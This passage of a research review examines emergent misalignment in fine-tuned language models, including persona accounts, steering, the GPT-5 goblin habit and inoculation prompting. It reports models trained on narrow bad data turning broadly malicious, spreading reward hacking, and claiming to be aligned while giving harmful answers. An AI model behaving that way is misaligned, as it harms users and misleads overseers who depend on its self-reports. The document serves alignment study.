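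The cosines can also change during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues argue that narrow data makes features' directions more similar. If two features are active in every training example, keeping them apart no longer helps the network, and merging them reduces interference with other features. Afterwards, both features read at about half strength on a text that contains only the first. In the terse cooking data, food and brevity always occur together, so they would be candidates for merging. This theory is about lost abilities rather than misalignment, and it makes the idealised assumption that each feature has its own row of weights.

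### Are harmful features closer to bad advice?

Minegishi and colleagues tested their account on Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss models. They used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with harmful behaviour, features associated with data that causes emergent misalignment, and features associated with data that doesn't. The features from data that causes misalignment were closer to the harmful features than those from the other data were, and this held for bad advice in several subjects.

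The account predicts this result, but the result is a correlation between datasets. Dangerous health advice is harmful text, so its features would probably lie near other harmful features whether or not closeness makes the behaviour spread. Removing the training examples closest to harmful features also reduced misalignment, but this intervention removes harmful content along with the overlap. A cleaner test would change the cosine similarity between two features without changing the training examples.

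The distances also depend on the autoencoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the features of a trained network are estimates. They cite a study of autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the activations in a misaligned direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original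 model would have computed. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect.

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the difference from random heads is large for finance and sports, which is good evidence that fine-tuning on separate narrow datasets changes some of the same parts of the model. We can't tell from this test whether overlapping features are the reason.

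### Predicting which prompts will change

If spillover depends on similarities that exist before fine-tuning, where it appears should be partly predictable from the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its coding version in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They ran hundreds of test questions through the models before fine-tuning and measured how strongly the activations pointed along 150 random directions. They then used a regression on these measurements to predict how harmless the models' answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, after LoRA training on risky financial advice or insecure code.

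The predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation between questions (R² of 0.22 to 0.52). The typical error fell from 24–27 points to 16–21. Shuffling the scores brought R² down to about zero.

This result is weaker evidence of overlap than it might seem, because the regression used no activations from the training data. It could have learned only that some kinds of question draw harmful answers from any less careful model. On the two larger sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores did correlate with the raw pretrained model's, at about 0.3 on average.

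In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that test questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed more like those prompts during fine-tuning. For each question, they measured how much of its original activation lay along the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations, and how well the main directions of change in the training prompts could reproduce the question's own change. At the last prompt token in a middle layer, the first measure accounted for 84% of the variation in the second, compared with 3% for 128 random directions. The relationship was much weaker in the final layer, at 26%, and the team tested only Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA. Two prompts can also shift alike without either answer becoming harmful.

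*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* links this overlap to behaviour. Models trained on behaviour that was right in one setting repeated it in another where it was wrong. Questions from the two settings already had similar activations before training, and training shifted them similarly. When the researchers moved a question's activations along that shift by hand, the misplaced behaviour appeared, which is evidence that the shift helps cause it. The spread was also limited, as prompt similarity would suggest. The models failed often in the matching setting, but none gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time to the eight questions from the insecure-code work.

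Forecasting the size of a side effect is harder. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged the activations of the training examples and added a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activations while it answered test questions. The training data looked harmless but changed the model's preferences. For Qwen3-14B, the results were mixed:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
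|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases out of four, but it badly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York when the preference collapsed. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so even the good predictions were partly fitted to the results.

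### Shared tasks matter more than shared topics

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether prompts are similar when they share a subject. To separate subject from task, they crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They then trained a model on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them.

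Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Training on bad medical tutoring, for example, caused more misalignment in financial tutoring than in medical critiques. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Some of the differences come from the prompts, since a request to summarise a passage leaves less room for a coherent but harmful answer than an open question about a risky investment.

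For more control, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which they had set the similarity of every subject and task. Task similarity again mattered more than subject similarity. Changes also spread more between subjects on tasks the model had learned well. The researchers suggest that the model uses the same computation for a well-learned task in every subject, so changing it in one subject changes it in all of them.

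This may help explain one of Zhang and colleagues' results. Overlap at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer, accounted for 84% of the variation in how prompts shifted. Overlap averaged across the whole prompt, which presumably reflects the subject more, accounted for only 25%. The engineer's terse cooking model might then be more likely to carry its terseness over to instructions for bleeding a radiator than to an essay on the history of bread.

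Askin and colleagues also separated the source of the bad behaviour from the training text by training a student model to match a misaligned teacher's next-token probabilities on responses written by another model. When the teacher had learned bad medical tutoring and the responses came from a model trained on bad sports summaries, the student gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts. Swapping the two reduced the rate to 5.0%, so the teacher determined where misalignment appeared. The text still affected how much misalignment there was. In another model, students trained on varied everyday prompts had an average misalignment rate of 71.5%, against 31.8% for students trained on maths problems. That fits the derivation, if maths problems have less in common with the test prompts.

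### One direction can be enough

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, whose bad-advice datasets made emergent misalignment easier to produce, also found that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause it. At rank 1, LoRA's B is a single column of numbers and A a single row, so for an input x the adapter adds

γ (A · x) B

to the matrix's output. The direction B is always the same, and only the amount varies with the input. The single gradient step fᵢxᵀ has the same form.

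An adapter this small can't hold separate instructions for giving bad investment tips and for wanting to enslave humanity. It can only move the activations back and forth along one line, so the variety in the answers must come from how the rest of the network responds to that movement. This strongly supports the idea that fine-tuning can strengthen something the model already has. However, a simple change in the weights needn't correspond to a single concept, because B may overlap with hundreds of features. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes far more weights, may also do something more complicated.

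Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced misalignment with one rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The adapter's direction turned suddenly partway through training. Turner and colleagues had linked such a turn to the onset of misalignment, but here it did not correlate with the misalignment rate. Answer length, a superficial property of the data, could also change the outcome. After the model was trained on risky financial advice, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

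A small adapter may cause more spillover than a large one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code. With a rank-1 adapter, 10.4% of all answers to the eight unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 1.3% at rank 64 and to about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a solution specific to insecure code requires a larger update than a small adapter can make, so the small adapter relies on a general misaligned direction instead.

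The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions had low rates of misaligned answers at every rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. The comparison also used one training run per rank, and the larger adapters fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the direction by adding it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. This made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. These tests indicate that the direction contributes to misaligned answers, though about half of them remained without it. Steering the model away from the direction during full fine-tuning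 on the same kind of advice raised the rate from about 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Random directions didn't have this effect. The model apparently learned to fit the bad advice in another way, which affected its other answers more.

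## How training on examples can shift the character a model plays

If a direction inside a network links bad medical advice to contempt for humanity, pretraining probably created that link. According to the persona account, it did so by teaching the model characters who combine such traits.

A persona is a character with stable traits that a model's answers express. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. On this account, fine-tuning on bad medical advice changes which of these characters the model's answers express, rather than teaching the model malice from scratch.

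Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out Anthropic's version of this idea, which they say many others had already proposed. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the assistant to become more like that character. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's code is probably not a careful, honest assistant. Someone who uses outdated names for birds probably lives in the 19th century, which would explain why the model trained on such names also gave the number of US states as 38.

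Training on descriptions of a character can also change how a model plays that character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### A weighted mixture of characters

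Suppose a model's answers come from a weighted mixture of characters. The probability of answer y to prompt x is then

p(y | x) = Σ w_c p_c(y | x), summed over every character c

where w_c is the character's weight and p_c(y | x) is the probability that this character would give the answer. The weights add up to 1. Each training example multiplies a character's weight by how well that character predicts it, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again:

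new w_c = w_c p_c(y | x) / p(y | x)

This is Bayes' rule, with the characters as hypotheses and the examples as evidence.

In an invented example, a model can play three characters. The careful one starts with a weight of 0.9899, the one that is malicious everywhere with 0.01, and the one that is malicious only in medicine with 0.0001. Either malicious character is twice as likely as the careful one to give each bad medical answer in the training data.

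Ten such answers double the two malicious weights ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. The three weights are now 0.9899, 10.24 and 0.1024, or about 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01 after dividing by their total. A question about car repairs would get the everywhere-malicious character's answer 90% of the time, up from 1%, even though the training data never mentioned cars.

More bad medical answers wouldn't make the change any narrower. Both malicious characters predict those answers equally well, so the everywhere-malicious one keeps its hundredfold lead however many we add. Only examples from outside medicine can separate the two. Suppose we add good answers about cars, each half as likely under the everywhere-malicious character as under the other two:

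| Character | Start | 10 bad medical answers | 10 bad medical, 10 good car answers | 20 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9899 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Malicious everywhere | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Malicious only in medicine | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

With ten examples of each kind, the evidence against the everywhere-malicious character cancels the evidence for it, and the careful character again has the most weight. The medicine-only character overtakes the careful one at fourteen of each, and has 99% of the weight by twenty.

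Viewing the model as a mixture of characters also fits the finding that training on insecure code caused little harmful behaviour elsewhere when the user in the examples had asked for such code. A careful character would write insecure code on request, so these examples are about equally likely under every character, and training on them hardly changes each character's weight in the mixture.

Gradient descent isn't literally Bayesian updating, though, and we can see the difference even in this small model. Let the weights be the softmax of three adjustable scores, and keep the characters themselves fixed. A gradient step then changes each score by

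η (new w_c − w_c)

where "new w_c" is the weight that Bayes' rule would give. With η = 1, the first bad medical answer raises the everywhere-malicious character's score by 0.0098 and the medicine-only character's by 0.0001. Bayes' rule would raise both by 0.69 relative to the careful character. So gradient descent starts much more slowly, and it favours whichever malicious character already has more weight. The hundredfold lead grows instead of staying fixed, which makes broad misalignment more likely than the Bayesian calculation suggests.

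Real training is more complicated than updating on evidence. Three passes through a dataset count the same evidence three times, and a higher learning rate acts like stronger evidence. A network also doesn't store a list of characters with a probability for each, and a gradient step can change the characters themselves as well as how likely the model is to play them. Marks and colleagues find that the view that fine-tuning simply conditions a model on evidence is somewhat too strong for the experimental results.

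### What changed inside GPT-4o

If fine-tuning brings out existing characters, it should strengthen features that already represented characters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle-layer activations for part of its pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. They then ran their 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose.

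The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misalignment.

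The most powerful of the ten features responded most strongly to pretraining passages in which morally questionable characters speak, and also responded to jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a character. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice.

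The toxic persona feature rose in every misaligned model examined, and its rise perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though models trained on that mix gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. That makes it a promising warning sign, at least for this kind of training.

The researchers suggest that amplifying a misaligned persona lowers the training loss because it makes the bad answers more probable, and that this also strengthens the persona's other habits. There is some support for this in the written reasoning of reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers, which occasionally named such a character, for instance "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

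The results fit a blend of characters better than a switch from one character to another, because no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement.

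### Tracing the features to web text

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. In the models trained on bad advice, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had grown stronger, while those for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity had weakened.

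They chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of what each feature responds to, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment when amplified. As a control, they also steered with features picked at random from the same pool of strongly changed features, because steering hard enough in any direction might disturb a model. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones, so a feature's meaning does affect the result.

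To find out where the features might have come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated each harmful feature. The top documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and coercion, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so these documents show only what kind of text could have shaped the features.

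The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. They paired each text with a suitable user prompt and had GPT-4o-mini clean it up while preserving its content and tone. This mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When they instead trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% incoherence. With questions and answers inspired by random documents, misalignment reached only 4.0% at the same learning rate.

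The persona account has a natural explanation for this. A villainous answer to a user is evidence about what the assistant is like, whereas a web page about a villain is only evidence that villains exist, which the model had already learned. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role. But the synthetic answers were also phrased the way a language model writes, unlike the human documents, and that phrasing might be what made them effective. Testing answers written by people in the same format would help determine which explanation is right.

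### Persona vectors as a measurement

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find features first and interpret them afterwards. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a trait that someone has already named. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a plain-language description of the trait is enough for an automated procedure to find its direction. The model answers questions under instructions that bring the trait out and under instructions that suppress it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

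v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Projecting a new answer's activations onto v gives a score for the trait. Researchers can track this score through a conversation or compare it before and after fine-tuning.

The same work found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, both prompts and training data moved models along these vectors, which fits the idea that training can act like a change of context. The "evil" vector also broke down into smaller features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A persona vector is therefore a useful summary of several features that tend to occur together, but we can't tell from a high score which of them is present.

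Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, used the evil vector to compare two kinds of training data. Both used OpenAI's questions about health, careers and cars, but one had answers that were merely wrong, while the other had answers GPT-5 wrote while playing an evil assistant. Training on the evil answers moved the models much further along the vector and made them far more malicious on unrelated questions, but barely changed their scores on a general knowledge test. Training on the wrong answers lowered those scores but produced almost no misalignment.

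This is good evidence that malice can spread beyond the training examples without a loss of ability. It is weaker evidence for a hidden character, because the evil answers were openly cruel and a model could have copied their tone. The near-zero result for wrong advice is odd, since other researchers had made the same Qwen model broadly misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. Su and colleagues describe their persona-vector evidence as correlational.

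### Does steering show what training did?

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that fine-tuning produced the behaviour in the same way.

The features that can cause misalignment may not be the ones through which fine-tuning causes it. In the open models, how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused when amplified. Amplifying a jailbreak-persona feature in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time. In Qwen and Gemma 2, adjusting the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models.

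Removing misalignment by steering is also poor evidence about its cause, because steering many different features works, and they can't all be the one thing that training changed. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's statements about its role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Qwen, strengthening one for safety warnings cut it from 20.7% to 2.5%.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a more direct test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description. In each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the activations differed, out of 5,120 dimensions.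 The resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

Adding this shared structure to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same size produced none. Keeping it out of the activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Removing it after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

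So the structure existed before training, and training seems to depend on it, though it's less clear why. A model that can't represent a reckless speaker may be unable to learn reckless advice at all, which would leave nothing to spread. The 36% figure suggests either that a trained model also expresses its misalignment in other ways, or that removing the subspace after training is a weaker intervention.

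### Distance from the training data as a rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. For each one, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average activations for the training prompts, and scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. Prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

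They grouped the prompts in batches of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Both choices can make a relationship look stronger than it is. But the pattern appeared in many layers, and a character that is malicious everywhere wouldn't produce it.

As a comparison, Li and colleagues told four models to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08 with this instruction, against −0.75 for the same models after training on insecure code. But the correlation with the evil instruction varied widely between models, and was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for OLMo. OLMo's correlation after fine-tuning was almost the same, at −0.65, so playing an evil character differs from being fine-tuned in some models but not all.

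Their other results are harder to explain by a single evil persona. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. In OLMo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the direction from insecure code was unrelated to the medical one. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%.

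One can modify the persona explanation by letting the weights in the mixture depend on the prompt. Medical training would then bring out the malicious character mainly on prompts that resemble medical ones. This is reasonable, since a prompt is also evidence about who is likely to be speaking, but it means that personas explain less. Similarity between prompts now predicts where misalignment appears, as it does in the tangent kernel explanation, and the character only helps to predict what form it takes.

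The misaligned character a model takes on can be inconsistent, with the model giving harmful answers but describing itself as aligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave harmful answers. When shown one of its own highly harmful answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own as the more likely only 14% of the time. By contrast, GPT-4o had said it wasn't aligned after being trained on insecure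 code.

Fine-tuning may damage the characters a model can play, as well as change which one it plays. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. The original GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time, and the version trained on insecure code did so 73% of the time. Its answers also varied more when it repeated the questions in the same role. It still followed a simple rating instruction perfectly, so it hadn't just lost the ability to give ratings as instructed.

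Much of this damage had little to do with misalignment, because training on secure code also raised the share of extreme ratings, to 48%. Across four model families, measured repeatability fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. A mixture of fixed characters doesn't account for these changes, and the assumption that the characters stay fixed is probably the least realistic part of the model.

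### What a persona adds to overlapping features

The toxic persona feature is itself a direction in activation space, so the persona and overlapping-feature explanations are compatible. The overlap account describes how strengthening one feature strengthens another. The persona account explains why those particular features overlap, and also predicts that the same words will have different effects if they imply a different speaker.

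The control with requested insecure code and the experiment with harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography both support that prediction. Nadaf found weaker support in Qwen. The first training step on unrequested insecure code pushed the model only about 7% further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code in an educational setting. A step on ordinary chat data pushed it further than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others, the opposite of the usual result.

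Nadaf also tested whether the same amount of bad data does more harm when it covers four subjects instead of one. Under the mixture, it should do slightly more, because bad financial answers count against a character that is malicious only in medicine. Replacing five of the ten bad medical answers in the example with bad financial ones would raise the everywhere-malicious character's weight only from 0.90 to 0.91. In the experiment, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose more than separate training on each subject could explain, by roughly a tenth of the total change. But this difference changed sign when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of good answers, and the rate of misaligned answers didn't clearly increase, so the test provides little evidence either way.

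A more serious problem is that the account can explain almost any result. A harmful model that admits to being misaligned can be described as playing a villain, and one that denies it as playing a villain who lies. Marks and colleagues discuss a case where Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct. They suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent assistant. That may well be right, but if every uncharacteristic answer counts as a failed portrayal, no answer can count against the account. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of personas. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that research describing misalignment in human terms uses ambiguous concepts and too few causal interventions.

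A fair test of the persona account would fix its predictions in advance. Researchers could write two sets of wrong answers to the same medical questions, one with mistakes an incompetent doctor would make and the other with mistakes a malicious doctor would choose, and fine-tune a model on each. The sets should match in tone, length and harmfulness. Because the questions are the same, neither set's prompts would be more similar to the test questions. If the persona account is right, the first model should become careless on unrelated topics such as cars and taxes, and the second should become cruel. If both models misbehaved equally often and in the same way, the character implied by the answers would not explain their misbehaviour.

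## Why some behaviours stay in their training context and others leak

A model plays different characters under different system prompts, the texts that developers place before a conversation to set the model's role. A habit trained under one system prompt sometimes stays with that character and sometimes spreads to prompts that the training never included.

### How a goblin habit spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, usually in metaphors, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, especially in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality's system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about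 78 times the rate in other responses.

The cause was a reward used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem. That explains the goblins under the Nerdy prompt. But training applied the reward only under that prompt, and as mentions rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

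If training had raised the word's logit by the same amount in every context, we would expect its probability to rise by about the same proportion in each. Suppose the word's probability at some point in an answer is 1% under the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% elsewhere. Adding 1.6 to its logit in both places multiplies each probability by almost five, to about 4.8% and 0.05%. Tomihari's measurements suggest why this could happen. A model's last activations are so similar across contexts that rewarding a word in one tends to raise its logit in the others.

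Mentions of goblins could also have spread without direct transfer between prompts. Developers often reuse a model's answers as supervised examples for later training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns the habit from them, perhaps under ordinary prompts. OpenAI found many creature words in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

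We can't tell from the rise in GPT-5.5 which route mattered more, because its training began before anyone had found the faulty reward. The rates tracked during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, are better evidence of direct transfer. A second run without the reward would have been a cleaner test, but OpenAI reported none. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. For GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex, OpenAI relied on an instruction not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the system prompt.

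### Distance from the default persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that how far a habit spreads depends on which character the training prompt evokes. They suggest that the default persona, the assistant a model plays when it isn't told to play another character, influences its answers under every system prompt. If so, training under a prompt that evokes the default persona would change something all the characters share, while training under one that evokes a very different character would mostly change that character.

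In the small experiment that motivated the idea, Zhao and Wu's team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt that told the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%. When the team told the original model to accept everything, its rate rose only to 76.1%. In both cases, the model's default behaviour partly persisted despite a direct instruction against it.

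They measure how closely a behaviour stays in its training context by its narrowness:

Δ = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts)

where B is the percentage of answers that show the behaviour. The average leaves out prompts that ask for it. For example, after training on goblin-filled answers under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others, so Δ is 16.6 percentage points. Reward hacking trained under the same prompt spread completely, with rates of 69.0% and 69.5%.

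The main experiment used 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two original models, 15 system prompts used in training and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking. The prompts included a secretary persona, an amnesiac persona and a string of random characters. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran 10,000 web texts through each original model under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. They calculated the cosine distance between this average and the average with no system prompt.

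Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt was further from the default persona. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract links narrowness to similarity with the default persona, but the results show the reverse. Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts only which prompts will keep a behaviour narrower than other prompts would, not how far a given behaviour will spread.

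The correlation has other possible explanations. A prompt far from the default may also be far from most of the test prompts, so similarity between the training and test prompts could produce the same pattern. One could check whether distance from the default still predicts narrowness among training prompts that are equally far, on average, from the test prompts. Some training prompts also asked for a behaviour the researchers were teaching, such as "Keep your reasoning short and concise", and a request like that can keep learning narrow for a different reason.

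When a model was trained to mention goblins under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the behaviour stayed fairly narrow, with a Δ of 61.9 points. This need not contradict OpenAI's experience, because Δ subtracts percentages, whereas OpenAI compared proportional increases. In the logit example, mentions grew almost fivefold under both prompts, yet Δ would be about 4.7 points out of a possible 4.8. A developer who cares about rare behaviour across a huge number of conversations should look at the proportions too.

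Zhao and colleagues tested which part of the input a behaviour depended on by running the fine-tuned models with some activations at one layer replaced by the original model's. They replaced the activations either at the system prompt or at the few tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same under every prompt. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones on the opening tokens. In one model whose reward hacking had spread widely, replacing the activations at the opening tokens in a single layer cut hacking from 72% to 46%. The result for broad behaviours is more informative, because almost any theory would predict that a behaviour that appears under only one system prompt depends on that prompt.

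The training interventions are better evidence of cause. In the first, the researchers trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under another prompt. Narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 when they skipped the first stage. Much of the difference arose because the first stage alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under prompts other than the second-stage one. But adding the second stage raised that rate to 68.0%, while the second stage alone produced only 0.4%, so the earlier training had made the later training spread. For reward hacking, the drop in narrowness is weaker evidence of this effect, because the second stage added only 6.5 points to the 64.5% that the first had produced.

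Before teaching the model any of the four behaviours, another experiment trained it to respond to 8,000 web texts under a particular system prompt as it would without one. This moved that prompt closer to the default persona, and whatever the model learned next under the prompt spread further in all nine conditions. With the playful mentor prompt, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, but that of goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, although the distance from the default had shrunk by 94%. Distance from the default persona seems to be one cause of narrowness, but something else must have kept the goblin behaviour mostly confined to the prompt. The team also used the idea to design a training penalty called persona-preserving regularisation.

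### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses the training context to limit spillover. Developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, keep the training answers the same, and leave the request out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits and shows them on unrelated prompts. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later wrote in Spanish with ordinary lower-case letters.

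The same team tried it on emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and, more surprisingly, answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. A later paper, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), reports a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, where misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

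Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising, and less surprising answers should change the model less. If a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1%, the gradient on that word's logit has a magnitude of 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 95%, the magnitude is only 0.05, so answers to other prompts change less too.

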